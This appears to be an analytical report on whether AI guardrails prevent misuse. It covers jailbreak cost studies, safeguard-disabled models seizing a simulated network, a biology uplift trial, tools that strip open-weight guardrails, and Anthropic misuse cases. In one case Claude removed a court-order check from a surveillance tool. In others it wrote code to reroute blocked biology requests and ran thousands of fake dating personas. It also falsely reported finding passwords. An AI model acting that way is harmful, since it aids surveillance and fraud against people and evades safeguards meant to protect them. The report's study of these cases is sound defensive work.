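An attacker needed little skill to break the two weaker models. Random combinations alone produced 63 of the universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 of those for Gemini.

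The figure for the two stronger models is less certain. If FAR.AI spent $14,200 on a model and found nothing, the true average cost of a successful attack could still be as low as about $4,700, because at that average a $14,200 search would find nothing 5% of the time. The search also covered only known techniques, while AISI's experts had to invent a new one to defeat the better defended of their two systems. A model can therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still fail against experts like AISI's.

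Preventing harm may depend more on the capable model with the weakest guardrails than on the one with the strongest. A person whom Fable refuses can try Grok for less than the price of a textbook. Switching helps them only if the second model knows enough to be useful, so a strong guardrail is most valuable on a model that is well ahead of the others.

Developers run their own automated searches on a much larger scale. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 hours of specialised chip time, equivalent to about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This effort shows that the company took the problem seriously, but not how many jailbreaks remain.

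### US tests of open-weight models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several leading Chinese open-weight models. In its 2025 study of DeepSeek, the company's models answered 94% of malicious prompts in jailbreaking tests, compared with 8% for US models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The study was part of a federal plan to evaluate foreign AI, so the US government had an interest in the comparison, but the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

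In June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

GLM-5.2's guardrails allowed it to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the guardrails of the US models in the comparison. But the model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

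NIST (2026) notes that a model's resistance to jailbreaks matters little once people run it on their own machines. The jailbreak-resistance score is more informative about use through a company's website. Downloadable models also keep getting more capable. CAISI found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, scoring 32% on one test.

### The same models with their guardrails off

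Testers can also turn off a closed model's guardrails, with the developer's help, to see what the model can do without them. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is, although it may want to impress customers with the model's abilities.

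AISI published a more detailed demonstration in December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI told OpenAI's models, with their safeguards disabled, to take control of the company's research systems.

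| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had only the objective and worked out the rest themselves, partly by doing original security research. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulated networks.

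The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and it was smaller and simpler than most real companies' networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result could therefore easily overstate how well the models would do against a well-defended company. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable judgement of the models' abilities, which more money or human guidance might extend.

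These abilities remain in the public version of Astra, behind its guardrails. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which requires a trial with people.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to learn the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The AI group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help with few safeguards in place.

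Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, four hours on using AI. They had to find out for themselves which materials they needed. The researchers defined three of the five tasks as the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

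Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference means very little, because two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

The trial was too small for the success rates the researchers saw. They had planned for 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect on novices, but the trial could have missed a moderate one.

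Other results suggested a moderate effect. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices succeeded at a task with the internet alone, that would mean about 28% with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing a null result on their main measure, it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance, but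 it uses much more of the data.

The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices could not spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

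### Writing instructions and following them

AISI found a much larger effect on written plans. It asked people without expertise to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with the internet group, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The difference in probability is smaller than the odds suggest. If 20% of the internet group had produced a feasible plan, about 54% of the AI group would have done so, or 2.7 times the share.

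The two results can both be right, because a model can write a plan in seconds, but a person with a good plan still has to do the laboratory work, including keeping cells alive and noticing when something has gone wrong. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in the one task where they could look for it. Even where the link exists, it may only mean that persistent people both ask more questions and do better work.

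Neither result measures how much a current model would help. Participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and none used a model from 2026. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems designed for biology make far fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, which were one of the main obstacles. People are also getting better at using AI. If sequence errors and inexperience with AI limited participants, a repeat would probably find more uplift, but better answers might make less difference if the problem was poor manual skill.

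The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Because they were inexperienced, the results provide little evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

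A larger trial would be expensive, because researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. By the time researchers had recruited these people, run the trial for eight weeks and published the results, developers would probably have replaced the tested models.

Even then, comparing an unguarded model with the internet would show how much harm there is to prevent, but not whether guardrails prevent it. To test that, the researchers would need a third group using the same model with its guardrails on.

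## What has been observed in use

The evidence from outside the laboratory consists of counts of altered models, companies' accounts of the misuse they caught, and illegal images that analysts found online. None of it comes from experiments that randomly assign people to models with or without guardrails. These records show that misuse happens, but they are much less useful for judging how common it is or how much guardrails have prevented.

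### Counting altered models

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested how easily people can remove an open-weight model's guardrails. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. A version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit-card details.

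The test shows that removing the guardrails takes little time and skill. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the article doesn't mention anyone checking whether the answers were correct, and the lethal dose of a well-known poison is in reference books.

The tool's maker told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before. He said people had downloaded those models 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and he has an interest in the tool looking popular.

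Even if the figures are right, download counts don't measure harm. One person may download dozens of models, or the same model several times, and automated systems download models too. Some people never run what they download, and others want a model that will write violent fiction. A person who asks for help with a crime may get a wrong answer or never act on a correct one.

The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) examined Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. It found over 6,000 models whose guardrails someone had removed by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. The research group AI Forensics (2026) reported over 2.9 million models on the site in July 2026, so the altered ones make up roughly 0.2%. This small share offers little reassurance, because everyone who wants an altered model can use the same good copy.

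Different definitions give very different totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified over 11,000 uncensored models, nearly twice the number NPR counted a year later, but NPR's figure covers only one method of removing guardrails. The paper's researchers started with a small set of labelled examples and trained a program to recognise uncensored models from their links to other models and to harmful datasets. This method can find models that nobody has labelled as uncensored, but it can also misclassify some. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which examined 8,608 collections of model files from Hugging Face, also found that the number of altered models was growing. The growth therefore seems real, but no single total deserves much confidence.

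### What people do with the altered models

Developers cannot monitor altered models on other people's computers, so most of what outsiders know about their use comes from people who talk about it. WXXI News describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get past a model's guardrails, and another user recommended the tool that the Financial Times tested. Several people on X said they used altered models to make pornography.

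These anecdotes show that people with harmful aims know about altered models and want them, but they don't establish that such a model helped anyone complete an attack. The man in the chat room may have been boasting, and the forum user may not have followed the advice. The anecdotes are some evidence of risk but a poor basis for estimating its size.

Removing refusals may also change how a model responds to someone in a dangerous state of mind. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US research consortium on counterterrorism, told NPR that some altered models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb. He worries about the effect on a person with no other social contact. Such encouragement could do harm even if the model's technical advice were useless. The uplift trials did not measure this effect.

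Altered models also have legitimate uses. Hunter says police may use one to simulate a possible terrorist attack, and security researchers need models that will discuss malicious software. A count of altered models therefore includes some used for legitimate purposes.

### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

The provider of a closed model can look at how people use it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

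Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself, including finding flaws, breaking in and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one type of task, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes.

The model's safety training failed because the operators lied about who they were and each task looked legitimate by itself. Monitoring eventually detected the activity because its volume and persistence were unusual. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims where appropriate. It did not publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the campaign went unnoticed. Detection came too late to prevent the confirmed intrusions, but it may have prevented others.

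Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, so they are not a reliable guardrail.

Outside experts could not check much of this account. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for lacking transparency and said that existing tools could do what it described. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published no technical traces of the campaign, such as the addresses of the attacking computers. Other organisations therefore could not find out whether the same group had attacked them. Anthropic's next major account of misuse included such traces for several cases.

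### Biological research that the guardrails blocked or allowed

That later account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) gives the account's release date as 10 September. Five of the cases involve scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, countries and techniques.

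| Research | What the guardrails did | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests | Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator regained access within days |
| Adapting avian influenza to mammals | Blocked this work on stronger models | The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker models over several weeks |
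| Immune evasion in viruses related to smallpox | Allowed the request, whose stated focus was weakening the virus | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms and toxins (two cases) | Allowed most of the work, by design | Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported countries |

In the chikungunya case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, which led Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. After the bans, the platform's developer changed it to send biology requests to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developer described the job as dealing with excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude later helped edit its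 results.

The guardrails worked better in the influenza case. They confined the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic says cannot do expert-level biology. The company estimates that the models mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and some help with planning. Anthropic is assessing damage done through its own product, but its estimate is plausible given the models' age.

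In the last three cases, the classifier worked as designed. Anthropic built it to stop novices from recreating known weapons capable of catastrophe, but these users were trained scientists working on new compounds or on a virus they said they wanted to weaken. The same work could lead to a painkiller or a vaccine. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such fields, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. This conclusion suits the company's business, since it already sells such access, but the cases support it.

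Serious dual-use research also appears to be a minority of what institutions of hostile states do with Claude. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to these institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Harm that a ban could not undo

In other cases, the finished product could run without Claude by the time Anthropic acted. One customer, probably a consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The platform can identify people by voice and match them against a national biometric register. At the customer's request, Claude removed a check for a court order from the feature that compiles a dossier on any phone number.

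Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the platform, which runs on local models. As with face recognition, correcting a bias in the platform's voice recognition would help the intelligence service find more people.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. The guardrails blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours why the test had failed. Before Anthropic closed the group's accounts, its members had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

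Guardrails performed unevenly even within one operation. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people in Iran, but it refused less consistently when the user split the work into innocent-looking pieces. In a fraud that used more than 20 dating apps, Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, so the deception was not visible in any single conversation.

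### Why the records are lopsided

A reader who compared these cases with the few anecdotes about altered open-weight models might conclude that criminals prefer closed models. The records cannot support that conclusion, because a case enters them only if somebody notices it:

recorded cases = actual cases × share detected

Almost no misuse of open-weight models on private computers is detected. If 1,000 people misused each kind of model, and the closed model's provider caught 40% of them, the records would contain 400 cases for the closed model and almost none for the open one.

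The share of misuse that is detected is also unknown for closed models. Anthropic used automated safeguards and investigations to find and ban 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If it caught half of all such accounts, there were about 1,660 in total, but if it caught 5%, there were over 16,000. A rise in bans could therefore mean more misuse, better detection or both.

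These figures probably under-represent people who hide their intentions well. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests usually come from less sophisticated users. The cases it describes in detail are also unrepresentative, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic can see only how its own models are used, and some of the operations also used other companies' models.

Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, the models with its strictest safeguards or most restricted access. The guardrails may have prevented harm, but attackers may instead have gone elsewhere or escaped notice. The absence of recorded cases does not show which explanation is right.

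If stricter guardrails push people from monitored models to unmonitored ones, recorded misuse will fall even if total misuse stays the same. The developer in the chikungunya case rerouted requests this way, and Anthropic learned of it only because he was still using Claude to write the software.

### Image generators

Images provide more direct evidence of harm, because a sexual image made from a photograph of a real person is already harmful, whereas weapon instructions harm nobody until someone follows them. In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Many of the results appeared in public replies, so outsiders could see them without the company's help.

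The Internet Watch Foundation found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and just over 4,500, which makes the monthly rate about 2.8 times as high as in 2025. These totals cover only still images, but the number of AI-generated videos has also risen sharply.

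These images met the legal definition of abuse material, so counting them measures harm much better than counting downloads. The count still depends on how many images analysts found and had time to assess, so an increase could partly reflect more searching. It also does not show whether the images came from closed generators or altered open-weight ones. Reports also rose at a separate British service that helps children get intimate images of themselves blocked online. It had already received 420 reports of suspected fakes in 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

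Some open-weight image models have no effective guardrail to remove. For AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), researchers gave the top nine image-editing models on Hugging Face an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for a topless version. Seven complied with the plain request. The group later built a prototype that automatically finds apps on the site that can make such images, which suggests that Hugging Face could find them too.

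Removal after a complaint can be slow. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that models of real people, many clearly intended for sexual content, were still on Hugging Face more than a week after another news outlet had reported them. In the UK, it is now illegal to adapt an AI model to make child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model. Prosecutors can therefore charge someone before any image exists, provided they can find that person.

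### When guardrails obstruct defenders

After an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its investigators turned to open-weight models to work out what the attackers had done, because closed models refused to help. Someone analysing an attack has to show the model malicious code and ask how it works, and an attacker may send much the same request. A refusal delays the victim's investigation while intruders may still be in its systems.

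Anthropic's own investigators did not have this problem in the GTG-1002 case. Anthropic says they used Claude extensively to analyse data from the attack, and argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial to defenders. That argument is sound only if defenders can get access. Vetting programmes are meant to provide it, but a company that discovers an intrusion at night cannot wait for an application to go through, so it would need approval before it knew it had a problem.

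The harm from refusing legitimate requests is even harder to count than misuse. A provider may record how many requests it refused, but it seldom learns which ones came from a hospital under attack, or what harm the refusal caused. The person refused may switch to another model, as Hugging Face's investigators did.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter defending open weights. The Hugging Face case shows one reason to support them. An organization responding to an attack can use a model without anyone's permission if it holds the weights, and sensitive evidence about the attack can stay on its own machines.

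The maker of the guardrail-removal tool told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what AI may talk about, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. Vetted access does entrench power to some degree, but his argument is stronger for security software or political speech than for instructions on growing a pathogen, which most people have no reason to want.

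The companies that release weights mostly defend their own testing. Google told the Financial Times that the removal of guardrails is a known challenge for all open models, and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said the company withholds versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Both approaches depend on how well a company can predict an altered model's abilities, and the public cannot check much of that judgement.

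WXXI News reports that a site that hosts models, such as Hugging Face, can limit access to those trained specifically for harmful purposes. GitHub, which hosts the removal tool, bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop them, because it has educational value for security researchers. The tool's maker says he is preparing to keep it available if sites act against it.

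Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the most important decision is whether to release the next, more capable one.

### How long a closed model's guardrails can matter

The Irish Times reports that open models have historically caught up with the leading closed ones within six to 12 months. The US government's 2026 test of GLM-5.2 found a gap of about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity.

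Open models take time to match closed ones, and removing their guardrails adds almost nothing to that delay. The maker of a tool for removing guardrails says he removed them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If a company launches a closed model with a dangerous new ability on 1 January and open models lag by four months, anyone with suitable computers could have that ability without guardrails around 1 May. With a lag of 12 months, they could have it around the following New Year.

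How useful a delay of this length is depends on what defenders do with it. In computer security they can do a lot. Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and repair flaws may keep an advantage over attackers who have only open ones. A few months seem less useful against biological threats, because new vaccines and controls on materials usually take longer than that to arrive.

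The lag also applies only to the most capable models, and many kinds of misuse do not require them. Someone who wants a script for a scam call can use an open-weight model from years ago, so the guardrails on a new closed model hardly affect that person.

The hardware needed to remove a model's guardrails slows some people down. Alice's chief executive says a laptop costing about $400 is enough, but that is true only of small models. A model as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 needs far more memory. An individual could rent the necessary computers, at some expense and with some risk of leaving a trail, while an organised group would have little difficulty getting them.

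Distillation may shorten the lag. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic disrupted unauthorised attempts by seven Chinese AI developers to train their models on Claude's answers. Its research found that this kind of training can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, and it has not shown how many months the copying saves them. But if the finding is right, a competitor could extract much of the ability needed to answer questions about viruses even if classifiers blocked every such question.
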